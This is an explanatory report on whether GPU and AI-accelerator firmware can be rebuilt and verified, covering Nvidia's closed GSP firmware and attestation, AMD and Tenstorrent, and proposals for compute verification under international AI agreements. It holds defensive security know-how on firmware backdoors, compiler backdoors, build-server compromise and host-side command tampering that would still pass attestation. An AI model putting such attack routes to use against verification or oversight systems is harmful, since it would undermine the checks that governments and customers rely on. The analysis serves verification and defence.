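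### What Nvidia opened in 2022

In May 2022, Nvidia released the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the part of its driver that runs in the operating system's core. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) reported that the released modules supported only GPUs of the Turing generation and later. Turing GPUs have a GSP, which the released modules depend on.

The largest part of an Nvidia driver is the resource manager, which sets up the GPU and allocates its memory and other resources. Nvidia has split it in two, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* explains. One half runs on the computer's main processor, and the other, GSP-RM, runs on the GSP. Nvidia could then publish the first half and keep the second closed.

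Hector Martin, a developer of Linux for Apple computers, complained that Nvidia had moved most of the driver into firmware and written an open driver that calls it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware* quotes his count of almost 900 functions. Gu and colleagues later used definitions from Nvidia's development kit to decode 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP-RM firmware. The two counts probably measure different things, so they don't show that the firmware has grown.

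Nvidia's technical reason for the change, given in *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, is that moving these tasks to the GSP can improve performance because the GSP can access the GPU's hardware with less delay. This is plausible, and Nvidia may have had both reasons. Either way, the code is now in a binary, whereas Linux users could have read it if Nvidia had kept it in the kernel modules.

The GSP firmware in driver 515.43.04, the version current at the time of the release, took up 39 megabytes, according to an analysis on threedots.ovh. That is more than 140 times the size of the Intel audio firmware that Kysela compared with a home-made build. Nvidia had also stripped out the function and variable names that would have helped someone understand the binary.

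The open-source driver Nouveau, which volunteers started long before 2022, can also use GSP-RM, and Nova, a newer open-source driver in the Linux kernel, uses it too. For Nouveau, developers extracted the GSP-RM files from Nvidia's closed driver and added them to linux-firmware. The smaller boot loaders that start GSP-RM were in the repository of Nvidia's open kernel modules, and the developers wrote a script to extract them. That repository therefore contains compiled programs as well as source, and anyone who builds the modules from it copies those programs instead of compiling them.

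As of late 2026, Nvidia doesn't appear to have released the source of GSP-RM or any other firmware in the table. Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the kernel modules and attestation tools as open and the firmware as closed.

### How a customer checks an H100

Nvidia offers attestation for GPUs in confidential computing mode. In this mode, the GPU works with a virtual machine that Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV protects, and encrypts the data that passes between them. Before sending any data, the customer runs a verifier, usually inside the virtual machine:

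1. The verifier collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU. One of these belongs to the device's permanent identity key, which Nvidia burned into the chip's fuses, and the other to the key that will sign the report. The remaining three come from the driver and lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.
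2. The verifier asks for a report and, as with TDX, supplies a random number for it.
3. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, each containing a hash, and a block of data that names the driver and VBIOS versions.
4. The verifier downloads the reference values for those two versions from Nvidia. They come in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, and the verifier checks Nvidia's signature on each.
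5. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with the values that the manifests allow. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The signing key gives some extra protection. The GPU derives it from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so changed firmware should produce a different key. OpenTitan's root key depends on its ROM in a similar way.

Nvidia publishes its verifier, a Python program, so customers can read the code that makes the comparison. Nvidia says that the measurements cover code, including the firmware, the VBIOS and microcode loaded by the driver, as well as fixed hardware settings, the state of the hardware after start-up, settings that change during operation, and some signed data in a proprietary format. But the manifests give the records only generic names such as Measurement_1, so a customer can't tell which of the 64 records covers GSP-RM.

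The word "driver" in these manifests is also misleading. A user of Nvidia's developer forum loaded a modified build of the open kernel module and found that attestation still passed. A reply to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained that the GPU measures its fuses, the VBIOS and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the kernel driver itself. Customers have to check the kernel driver as part of their virtual machine, for example through the processor's own attestation.

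GPU attestation covers the closed firmware but not the driver, whose source is public. Customers can check the driver themselves by building the virtual machine's contents reproducibly and comparing the machine's measurement with their own reference value, but they can't do this for the firmware.

### What a match proves

If the measurements match and nobody has extracted the GPU's keys, the customer knows that the report came from a genuine Nvidia GPU running firmware Nvidia approved. A dishonest cloud operator couldn't flash an altered VBIOS or load an altered GSP-RM without causing a mismatch. This is useful because the operator is most customers' main worry.

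Checking firmware against Nvidia's manifests doesn't protect against tampering with the build, because Nvidia generates the manifests as part of the driver and VBIOS builds. If an intruder compromised one of Nvidia's build servers, as happened at SolarWinds, and added code to GSP-RM, the build would produce a manifest with the hash of the altered firmware, Nvidia would sign both, and every customer's check would succeed. A deliberate backdoor by Nvidia would also pass.

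Using another company's verifier doesn't change this. Intel runs an attestation service that accepts reports from both its processors and Nvidia's GPUs. But according to Intel's documentation, an Nvidia service checks the GPU's part against the values in Nvidia's manifests, so the customer still relies on Nvidia alone to verify the GPU.

A server can need many manifests. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, shows that Nvidia's service has separate entries for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, network cards and switches. Each applies to a specific version, such as driver 535.104.05 for Hopper. Anyone can download them, though Nvidia says it collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity to provide the attestation service.

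Nvidia's customers can't calculate reference values from source, as Intel's can for the TDX module. But the driver includes the GSP-RM file, so if Nvidia documented which measurement record covers that file and how the GPU computes the hash, customers could calculate the expected value themselves instead of taking it from the manifest. They would then know exactly which binary a remote GPU was running, and could keep a copy and disassemble it. The forum user asked whether it was possible to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply didn't address this. Even with a matching hash, customers without the source would still have a 39-megabyte binary to understand.

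Outsiders can also learn about the firmware by observing it as it runs. Gu and colleagues recorded the traffic between the driver and the GSP and found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands but leaves most of the surrounding data readable. A malicious host could change some of that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers also read all of the more than four million register addresses in a 16-megabyte region of the H100. In confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned a value, and the researchers couldn't tell what most of these were for.

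This kind of testing can find faults in how firmware behaves, and the team reported the faults it found to Nvidia. But the testing is a poor way to rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor might do nothing until it received one particular command.

### What else would stand in the way

If Nvidia released its firmware source, outsiders would first need the compilers Nvidia uses. Part of the code is in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada with tools that can prove a program free of certain faults, such as writing past the end of an array. AdaCore, which sells a compiler and proof tools for SPARK, announced in *NVIDIA is joining the Ada and SPARK adopter wave* (2019) that Nvidia had chosen Ada and SPARK for its next generation of security-critical GPU firmware on RISC-V. In a later article about a talk at the DEF CON 33 security conference, AdaCore's Andrea Bristol writes that Nvidia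 uses SPARK for "selected" components.

AdaCore has an incentive to make the adoption sound broad, so "selected" is probably accurate. Nvidia doesn't seem to have documented how much of GSP-RM is in SPARK or which compiler builds the rest.

SPARK needn't be as serious an obstacle as Cadence's closed compiler was for Sound Open Firmware, because GCC can compile Ada. A rebuilder would still need the compiler version Nvidia used, with any changes AdaCore or Nvidia had made to it. If that version were available, SPARK could make a rebuild more valuable, because an outsider could rerun the proofs on the source and then show that the shipped binary came from that source. At present, customers have to trust that Nvidia proved the right properties and compiled the code it had proved.

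Signature checks would prevent owners from running a changed build with full access to the hardware. Falcon controllers on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and on earlier GPUs have three security levels: non-secure, light-secured and heavy-secured, the highest. Heavy-secured code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware checks its signature before running it. A controller can run light-secured code only if heavy-secured code on another controller has loaded it.

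These levels also matter for ordinary start-up. Before GSP-RM can run on an Ampere GPU, a program called FWSEC has to set up a write-protected region of memory, which only heavy-secured code may do. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* explains that FWSEC is stored in the VBIOS and also checks the firmware for other controllers. If owners compiled their own FWSEC without Nvidia's signature, it wouldn't have the privileges to set up that region.

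Signatures are less of a problem for comparing builds. On Hopper, the driver reads the hash, key and signature from the file for the GSP's first program and passes them to the FSP separately from the program's address. A rebuilder who knew the file's layout could therefore exclude those fields from the comparison.

Encryption doesn't seem to be an obstacle for the largest file, the GSP firmware. In the analysis on threedots.ovh, ordinary tools could list its sections, so Nvidia hadn't encrypted the file as a whole. It's less clear whether Nvidia encrypts the small heavy-secured programs. If it does, outsiders would need unencrypted copies to compare with their own builds.

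### AMD's binaries and an unfinished promise

AMD also supplies its GPU firmware as binaries in linux-firmware. When developers added Nvidia's 62 megabytes of GSP files, AMD's folder already held 80 megabytes, according to Phoronix. AMD's folder covers more than a decade of GPUs, so the larger total doesn't mean that one AMD GPU has more firmware than one Nvidia GPU. AMD was still adding files in 2026, when the linux-firmware change log listed new binaries for the small processor that controls displays.

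AMD's licence for these files lets others copy and distribute them only in binary form, and forbids reverse engineering, decompilation and disassembly. A researcher who can't get the source and disassembles the machine code instead would therefore break AMD's terms, at least where the law allows such a ban.

AMD has promised to publish one important part of its GPU firmware, the Micro-Engine Scheduler (MES), which decides when the GPU runs each piece of graphics or computing work. Tiny Corp, a company founded by George Hotz, had trouble with the scheduler while testing AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics cards for AI, and asked AMD to open at least that firmware. In April 2024, AMD replied that it would release documentation first and source code afterwards, according to Phoronix's *AMD Working To Release MES Documentation & Source Code*.

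AMD published the documentation later that year without requiring a confidentiality agreement. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* reported that the source code was still going through AMD's review. The document, which was still available on AMD's developer site in May 2026, introduces the scheduler's design and isn't meant as a programming guide. There is no clear sign that AMD has since released the source code.

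The document covers RDNA 3, the design of that generation of Radeon graphics cards. AMD's Instinct data-centre accelerators have used a different design, so the promised source code might have been of limited use for checking them. It might also have been incomplete, as AMD's SEV source code seems to be.

### Tenstorrent's open and closed firmware

The management firmware for Tenstorrent's Blackhole AI accelerator runs on Zephyr. Tenstorrent publishes the firmware in a public repository under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but its *TT-Zephyr-Platforms* says a separate licence covers some "additional binary artifacts".

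Tenstorrent builds firmware for two controllers. The Zephyr Project's *Infinitely Scalable Blackhole™ PCIe Boards* describes the first as a cluster of ARC processors inside the accelerator and the second as an ordinary Arm microcontroller on the board. The table also includes the parts that seem to be closed.

| Part | Role | Can outsiders compile it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip management firmware | power, clock speeds, temperature, high-speed connections, communication with the host computer | yes |
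| Board management firmware | power-on, fans, some sensor readings | yes |
| MCUboot, the boot loader for both | checks and starts the two programs above | yes |
| ERISC firmware | sets up and maintains the Ethernet links between chips | probably not |
| MRISC firmware | handles the accelerator's memory | probably not |
| ROM boot loader | loads MCUboot when the chip starts | no sign of published source |
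| All firmware for Wormhole, the previous accelerator | chip management and Ethernet links | no |

Tenstorrent's *Getting Started* describes the build. A tool downloads the source, the right version of Zephyr and a free toolchain, so rebuilding doesn't require a compiler licence. The last preparation step is a command that downloads "binary blobs (firmware components)".

That guide doesn't list the blobs, but the release notes strongly suggest that they include the Ethernet and memory firmware. Tenstorrent gives both their own version numbers and announces updates to them as finished components. In February 2026, for example, version 19.5.0 of the complete firmware contained version 1.8.1 of the Ethernet firmware for Blackhole. The notes for Wormhole explicitly mention a "Wormhole FW blob".

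Both of Blackhole's probable blobs deal with training, which both memory and Ethernet links need. The Ethernet firmware's change log lists many adjustments to timings and signal settings, some for individual types of cable. Tenstorrent's *v19.11.0* lists loading the MRISC firmware and training the memory as separate stages of start-up. Intel and AMD also keep memory training closed in their PC firmware. The three companies may have similar reasons, such as agreements with the designers of the memory circuits, but Tenstorrent doesn't appear to have given one.

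In December 2025, Tenstorrent switched the Wormhole firmware to Zephyr's free ARC toolchain but still distributed the result as a blob, so the compiler isn't what keeps the firmware closed.

Two builds can still match despite the blobs. Zephyr's build system identifies each blob by a checksum, so everyone who builds the same version should download the same files. As with coreboot, a match wouldn't show how Tenstorrent made the blobs.

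### Whether a Tenstorrent release can be rebuilt

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a Tenstorrent release and an independent build. According to Tenstorrent's *Release Process*, an engineer marks a version of the source with a signed tag, which starts an automated build on GitHub. The build signs both management programs with a private key and prepares a draft release. Once someone publishes the draft, nobody can edit it. The process has many checks, including tests by a separate qualification team, but no second build to check that the result is the same.

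A rebuilder would start in a good position, because the tag identifies the exact source and the tools are free. At startup, the firmware also reports its version, including part of the commit hash, and the toolchain version. The private signing key is the one input Tenstorrent clearly can't share. MCUboot stores the signature in a separate area after the program, so the missing key needn't prevent a comparison. Only a test would show whether anything else differs, such as a path or a date.

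Such a test would also help Tenstorrent's own engineers. Once a release candidate has passed its tests, they remove the "rc" label from the version number and build the firmware again, so the file customers receive is always slightly different from the one the qualification team tested. Dasharo's developers built a comparison tool for their laptop firmware partly to address this problem. If Tenstorrent's build were reproducible, its engineers could show that only the version number and the parts of the file that depend on it had changed.

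Owners of a Blackhole card can run firmware they have changed, unlike owners of laptops with Intel Boot Guard, but this has become harder. Since version 19.0.0, the official boot loader on the board's microcontroller rejects programs without Tenstorrent's production signature. Tenstorrent's *Firmware Signing Key Conflict (v19.0.0+)* describes three workarounds: owners can replace the boot loader with a development version, go back to a release from before 19.0.0, or install their own build from the start when they use the recovery tool.

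This freedom makes verification harder. Tenstorrent's *Bootloader Architecture* explains that the accelerator's ROM checks each program in the board's flash memory only with a CRC, a short checksum that detects accidental damage, so anyone who changes a program can calculate a new CRC for it. The host computer can also write to any part of that flash, so an attacker who controls the host could replace the boot loader, the first program that the ROM loads. The start-up process produces no signed measurement like those of an H100, so a remote customer who had rebuilt the firmware perfectly could not reliably check whether a card was running it.

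Someone with access to the card could check its firmware with *tt-flash*, Tenstorrent's firmware installer, which can also compare the flash with what it should contain. But *tt-flash* reads the flash by sending commands to the chip management firmware, and altered firmware could return the expected bytes. An inspector could avoid this by connecting directly to the flash chip. There is little to read, since the main program and its recovery copy each have 512 kilobytes of space. The board management firmware runs from memory inside the microcontroller, so reading it would take a different method.

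In early 2026, Tenstorrent decided to sell its p150 cards with 120 working cores instead of 140, and firmware version 19.5.0 made the same change to cards that customers already owned. The company announced the change and said that typical workloads would lose only 1 or 2% of their speed. Firmware that can turn off cores could presumably also leave them on and report that they were off.

### Caliptra in accelerators

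Caliptra, CHIPS Alliance's open root of trust that companies build into larger processors, could give GPUs a first layer of firmware that outsiders can rebuild. It's hard to say which accelerators on sale contain it. Soon after the project's announcement in 2022, the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to put Caliptra into their own chips in 2024, and AMD to follow soon after. The newsletter also expected Microsoft and Google to require it in chips they buy.

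Those were plans, and helping to develop Caliptra, as Nvidia does, doesn't mean a company has shipped a chip with it. The documents on Nvidia's Hopper (2022) and Blackwell (2024) GPUs name the FSP as the internal root of trust and don't mention Caliptra. Tenstorrent's account of how Blackhole boots doesn't mention it either. A buyer who wants to rely on Caliptra would have to ask the manufacturer whether a particular model has it and which version.

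Caliptra would cover a small share of an accelerator's firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *SPI Flash Layout* shows how a manufacturer might arrange the firmware in a chip's external memory. One image contains Caliptra's first mutable code and runtime firmware. The memory also holds a manifest, the firmware for a second management processor, and any number of images that the manufacturer adds. If an accelerator had a 39-megabyte program like Nvidia's and Caliptra's image took up a full megabyte, Caliptra would account for 2.5% of their combined size.

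Caliptra is more important than its size suggests because it would measure other firmware. If outsiders rebuilt Caliptra's code and confirmed that the chip contained it, they would have more reason to trust the hashes in an attestation report. They would still need the source of the other images to find out what those hashes stood for.

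## What rebuilding accelerator firmware would require

A state that uses chips to check whether a rival is keeping an AI agreement can't simply trust the company that made them, as most cloud customers do when they worry only about the company that runs the server. Suppose two states agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Each state is then both a prover, which has to show that its own data centres obey the limit, and a verifier, which checks the other's. AI chips could sign records of what they compute, but the verifier can rely on those records only if it can rely on the firmware that writes them.

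*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, assumes that a chip's designer, manufacturer, operator and users may all be working together on a government's orders. On that assumption, China would get little assurance from Nvidia's signature on its GPU firmware, as would the United States from Huawei's signature on its AI chip firmware. Each state would want to know what source code the other's firmware was built from.

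### What the proposals ask of firmware

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that controls everything going in and out. The whole design, called a FlexHEG, would be open source so that every party could audit it. The processor's firmware would contain the agreed rules and accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties, for example five out of seven, had signed it.

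They add that updates could be "compiled from open source code by the chip owner". This comes close to requiring a reproducible build, because a signature is valid for only one exact file. If the owner's build differed from the signed one by a single byte, the processor would reject it.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering in more detail. Its 25 design goals include the absence of backdoors and a way for third parties to verify the system. In its pseudocode for updates, the device hashes the new firmware with SHA-256 and counts the valid signatures on that hash from different parties. The pseudocode doesn't cover how a party decides whether to sign. A party that received only a binary would have to trust whoever built it. But if each party compiled the published source and signed the hash of its own result, five valid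 signatures would also be evidence of five matching rebuilds.

Baker and colleagues set out four steps for every layer of a verification system, including firmware: disclose the design, check that the device uses it, test it for vulnerabilities and fix what the tests find. For the second step they mention secure boot and a "secure compiler". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that the parties have to verify a system "from the ground up", because a claim about any layer depends on all the layers beneath it. They want rival states to develop the verification technology either in public or jointly, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons.

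| Proposal | Open source | Auditing | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues | the whole design | outside audits | chip owners could compile updates |
| Petrie and Aarne | the guard processor and its rules | audits, and scans of randomly chosen chips | no apparent requirement |
| Baker and colleagues | one of several ways to disclose a design | formal proofs, simulated attacks, chip scans | a "secure compiler" |
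| Harack and colleagues | public or joint development | mutual inspection, rewards for finding flaws | no apparent requirement |

None of the four seems to call for reproducible builds by name. This is a gap, because an audit of open-source firmware covers the source but not the binary the chip runs.

### The requirements and who would have to meet them

Verifiers would first need an inventory of every part that stores or runs code. Nvidia hasn't published one for its GPUs, and a GPU is only one part of a server. Petrie and Aarne describe network cards with programmable processors that can read a GPU's memory, and a plug-in module that manages the whole server. Memory makers are also trying to put processors into their chips. The GPU maker, its suppliers and the server maker would each have to list their parts, including ROMs. Inspectors could then take randomly chosen servers apart and compare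 them with the list. They would probably notice an unlisted flash chip. But finding an unlisted processor inside a listed chip would require stripping the chip layer by layer, which destroys it.

They would also need source code for everything on the list, and the manufacturer may not own all of it. Intel, AMD and Tenstorrent all keep memory-training code closed, possibly because of contracts with other companies. The manufacturer would have to renegotiate such contracts or write new code, and a government that wanted the agreement to work could pay for this or require it by law. The government might also have to relax its own export rules, since American restrictions delayed purchases of test equipment for Britain's Huawei centre. For companies that refuse to publish their code, Baker and colleagues suggest confidential disclosure. They note that this would risk less than it might seem to,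 because much of the leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already.

Both states must be able to run the same tools, perhaps many years later. The manufacturer would have to archive the complete build environment for each release. Its compiler supplier would have to grant both states a permanent licence that works without a licensing server and allows them to publish their results.

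The two states are also unlikely to trust the same compiler. If the source of the manufacturer's compiler is available, each state can test it by diverse double-compiling, starting from a compiler it trusts. American and Chinese testers would start from different compilers, and both should end up with an exact copy of the manufacturer's. If the manufacturer's compiler is closed, its maker would have to show both governments the complete source.

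Build parameters should be the easiest requirement to meet. The manufacturer's build system could record every date, version number, directory and random seed, then publish the record with the release, much as Debian's servers do. Publishing seeds that protect against attackers, such as the one used to shuffle the Linux kernel's data structures, may be controversial.

Code has to be kept separate from signatures and from device-specific data such as keys. In new products, chip designers can put them in separate files. For products already on sale, the manufacturer can publish each file's layout, so that verifiers know which bytes to leave out, and supply unencrypted copies of any encrypted code. The manufacturer would also have to share control over updates. Baker and colleagues want a way to revoke the keys of a designer that the other side doesn't trust.

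Finally, the hardware has to measure every part in the inventory, and the manufacturer has to document which measurement covers which file. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains that each stage of start-up normally measures the next before handing over control. Nothing measures the first stage, so designers should keep it as small and simple as possible. Baker and colleagues add that malicious firmware could hide its presence when it reports on itself, as Thompson's compiler did. They suggest physically scanning the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that contains the first boot program.

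Baker and colleagues also consider how to obtain reference values when the chip's designer can't be trusted. The two states could jointly emulate a correct start-up inside a protected region of a processor and record the measurements. With reproducible builds, each state could calculate the values alone if it knew how the chip combines its hashes. Joint emulation would still help with measurements that depend on settings or on the order programs load in.

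Only the chip's designer can add missing measurements to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years, and that the older chips might then stay useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Replacing chips sooner would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

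### How often every component would match

Suppose an accelerator's firmware has 20 separately built components and each independently matches 95% of the time, about the rate at which outsiders can recreate the packages in Debian's stable release. All 20 would match in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of releases. The other 64% would contain at least one mismatch even if nobody had tampered with them.

The next table gives the share of releases in which everything matches, for other numbers of components and other success rates.

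| Chance that each component matches | 10 components | 20 components | 40 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |

In practice, components that share a compiler or a build script would tend to fail together, so more releases would match completely. If the 20 components always succeeded or failed as a group, 95% of releases would match. The success rate should also rise over time, because an engineer who removes a stray date from one release usually removes it from later ones too.

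Harack and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show how adding independent checks can strengthen verification. If a cheating state has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, it has only a 1% chance of getting past both. But adding components to a release makes it less likely to pass, because every component has to match.

Cankaya warns in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a failed hash check doesn't show its cause, which could be an attempt to cheat, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya is writing about records of AI workloads, but the same is true of firmware.

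A mismatch may be weak evidence of tampering if untampered releases often fail to match too. For a rough calculation, suppose that someone tampers with one release in 1,000 and that tampering always causes a mismatch. If 64% of untampered releases also fail to match, a mismatch raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 0.16%. If only 5% of them failed to match, it would raise the probability to about 2%. With 20 components, getting the failure rate down to 5% would require each component to match 99.7% of the time.

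The agreement will soon collapse under false accusations if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but if it accepts every technical excuse, real cheaters can use the same excuses.

### Resolving a mismatch

Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the problem to error or malice, but doesn't specify the steps. For firmware, the procedure could look like this:

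1. Before the agreement takes effect, both states rebuild a year's worth of old releases. They fix the faults they find and list the harmless causes that remain.
2. When a new release doesn't match, neither state installs it. Each side keeps the source, tools and binaries it used and sends the other their hashes, so that nobody can change the evidence later.
3. Each side builds the component again on the same computer. If one side's two builds differ from each other, the fault is probably in the compiler or the build script.
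4. If each side's results are consistent but still differ from the other side's, they exchange complete build environments and try again. A match at this point suggests that somebody had the wrong tool or parameter.
5. If the results still differ, the two sides find the bytes responsible. The manufacturer has to identify the cause, remove it and issue a corrected version that both sides can match.
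6. If the manufacturer misses an agreed deadline, inspectors from both states examine its build servers and logs. They also check a sample of devices to make sure that nobody has installed the release.
7. If the cause is still unknown, the manufacturer withdraws the release.

The fifth step is stricter than the British rule for Huawei's products, which allowed inspectors to accept a difference they could explain. Rival states may disagree about whether an explanation is true, but both can check whether a corrected build matches.

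Firmware is easier to deal with than the workloads Cankaya has in mind, because both sides can compare a release before anyone installs it and reject it without deciding whether somebody cheated. This doesn't provide the clear attribution Cankaya wants, and if the release was meant to fix a serious vulnerability, rejecting it leaves that vulnerability unpatched.

A state could also cause mismatches on purpose, to delay an update or to get its inspectors into a rival's build servers. Cankaya's system has a similar weakness, because a device could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately produced a fault. Cankaya proposes agreeing on a maximum number of faults, beyond which the other side becomes suspicious. The parties could limit unmatched firmware releases in the same way.

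### Closed rooms and independent laboratories

A manufacturer that won't publish its source code could let inspectors from both states compile it in a closed room. The manufacturer would keep its secrets, but other countries that had joined the agreement would have to trust the inspectors' account of the result.

The two sides would also have to agree on whose computers to use for the rebuild. The manufacturer could rig its own computers to report a false match, and the inspectors could use theirs to secretly copy the source code.

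Cankaya describes an isolated room for checking AI workloads, which could solve this problem. The prover, the verifier and a third party would each supply a computer, with different hardware and software. All three computers would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the room unless their outputs agreed.

Compiling firmware would suit such a room very well. The only output is a 32-byte hash that the manufacturer knows in advance, so the manufacturer would notice any attempt to send out something else. But this works only if the build is reproducible. With a non-deterministic compiler, three trustworthy computers could calculate three different hashes, and the room would release nothing.

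Someone would still have to read the source and look for backdoors. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre equipment, launched a programme for commercial reviews of this kind, called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.). A manufacturer gives its firmware source to an approved independent laboratory, which searches it for vulnerabilities. The laboratory then publishes a short report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the problems that remain. The manufacturer therefore doesn't have to show its source to every large customer.

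A state could use the hash in such a report as a reference value. The hash would be much more useful if the laboratory had calculated it from its own build of the reviewed source, because a hash copied from the manufacturer wouldn't show that the binary was built from that source.

S.A.F.E. was meant for companies buying equipment, and the manufacturer pays for the review. China would have little reason to believe an American laboratory's report on an American GPU. The result would be more convincing if a Chinese and an American laboratory each rebuilt the firmware and published the same hash.

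### A small open processor guarding a closed GPU

A FlexHEG would greatly reduce how much firmware outsiders have to rebuild. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, the guard processor sits on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator. It can log, encrypt or block that data, and recompute random samples of the accelerator's work to check the results. The accelerator's own firmware could stay closed. Designing the guard would take an estimated 10 to 40 person-years.

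The version of the guard that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising for existing servers replaces the network card, so it would miss the data that GPUs exchange over direct links. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second over those links, compared with 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. The guard could try to fill the gap by reading the GPU's memory, but Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake what it reads.

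The guard also has to be fast and easy to inspect, and these aims conflict. Petrie and Aarne would like it to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they think a slower guard might be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites OpenTitan as a precedent for open-source processors but notes that they are far slower than leading AI hardware. A faster guard would probably need a more advanced manufacturing process. Harack and colleagues know of no way to inspect an advanced chip fully without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. Both states could therefore rebuild the guard's firmware exactly and still miss a malicious circuit in the chip that runs it.

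Petrie and Aarne suggest buying guards from three manufacturers and acting on the majority's result, although a single compromised guard might then be able to sabotage the accelerator. They also think state attackers could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

### Designs that need no mutually trusted chip

Cankaya thinks researchers should mostly stop trying to build AI chips or general-purpose processors that two rival states can both trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on trusted electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can hide a malicious circuit without adding components by changing how the factory treats the silicon, which is nearly impossible to see under an electron microscope.

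In Cankaya's alternative, each state relies only on digital devices that it trusts itself:

1. Taps on the network cables of a group of AI servers hash all the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The prover takes the matching data into the isolated room, where each party's computer repeats the AI computation and compares the result with the one recorded.
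4. Simple glass splitters give both sides identical copies of everything that leaves the taps or the room. Both sides can examine the splitters under a microscope.

Neither state would need to rebuild the other's firmware, because even a closed GPU could help repeat a computation. A small trusted device would give the GPU the inputs but withhold the result the prover claimed, so malicious firmware couldn't simply return the expected answer.

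The system would still depend on repeatable results, but from AI models instead of compilers. The same model can give slightly different outputs for the same input if a GPU adds numbers in a different order. Cankaya cites Verde, a project that obtained bit-for-bit identical results on several types of Nvidia GPU by fixing the order of the arithmetic.

Cankaya's paper is a working draft, and parts of the system, such as a fixed-circuit device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, haven't been built yet. The data centres would also need guards, sensors and inspections for as long as the agreement lasted. But Cankaya aims to use parts already on sale and to install the system within weeks or months, whereas replacing old accelerators with redesigned ones would take roughly four to eight years, going by Petrie and Aarne's figures.

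Rebuilding accelerator firmware would still be worthwhile as an additional check. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, one of which is security features in the AI chips. They expect that layer to give the clearest view of what the chips compute, but also to have the most severe security problems.

### Recreating source code with AI

Outsiders may eventually be able to produce readable source code without the manufacturer's help. In matching decompilation, programmers write new source for a finished program and adjust it until it compiles to an identical binary. Video game enthusiasts have done this for years, often in volunteer teams. By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to recreate the source of commercial games much faster, according to 404 Media's article on the closure of the website decomp.dev, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts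 Down...* (2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check each attempt against the original.

Nobody appears to have published a matching decompilation of accelerator firmware. Nvidia's GSP firmware would be an obvious candidate, since anyone can download it and Nvidia hasn't encrypted the file as a whole. If the decompilation succeeded, anyone with the right compiler could turn the recreated source into Nvidia's exact binary, and reviewers could read that source instead of 39 megabytes of machine code.

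The method needs a readable binary, which rules out AMD's encrypted boot loaders and any ROM that outsiders can't copy. It also needs the original compiler, which may require a licence. AMD's terms for its GPU firmware forbid decompilation. The recreated source wouldn't contain the original code's names and comments, and an AI agent might choose misleading ones. The code itself could also differ from the original, because different source code can compile to the same binary.

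A compiler backdoor like Thompson's could go undetected too. An agent could write clean source, but the compiler would add the backdoor again, so the two binaries would match. Reviewers would have to examine the machine code as well, or test the compiler separately.

Even a complete and accurate decompilation wouldn't show that a particular GPU was running the firmware, so verifiers would still need the measurements. But decompilation could make manufacturers more willing to publish their source code, because keeping it secret protects them much less if a rival's intelligence agency can recreate readable code from the binary.
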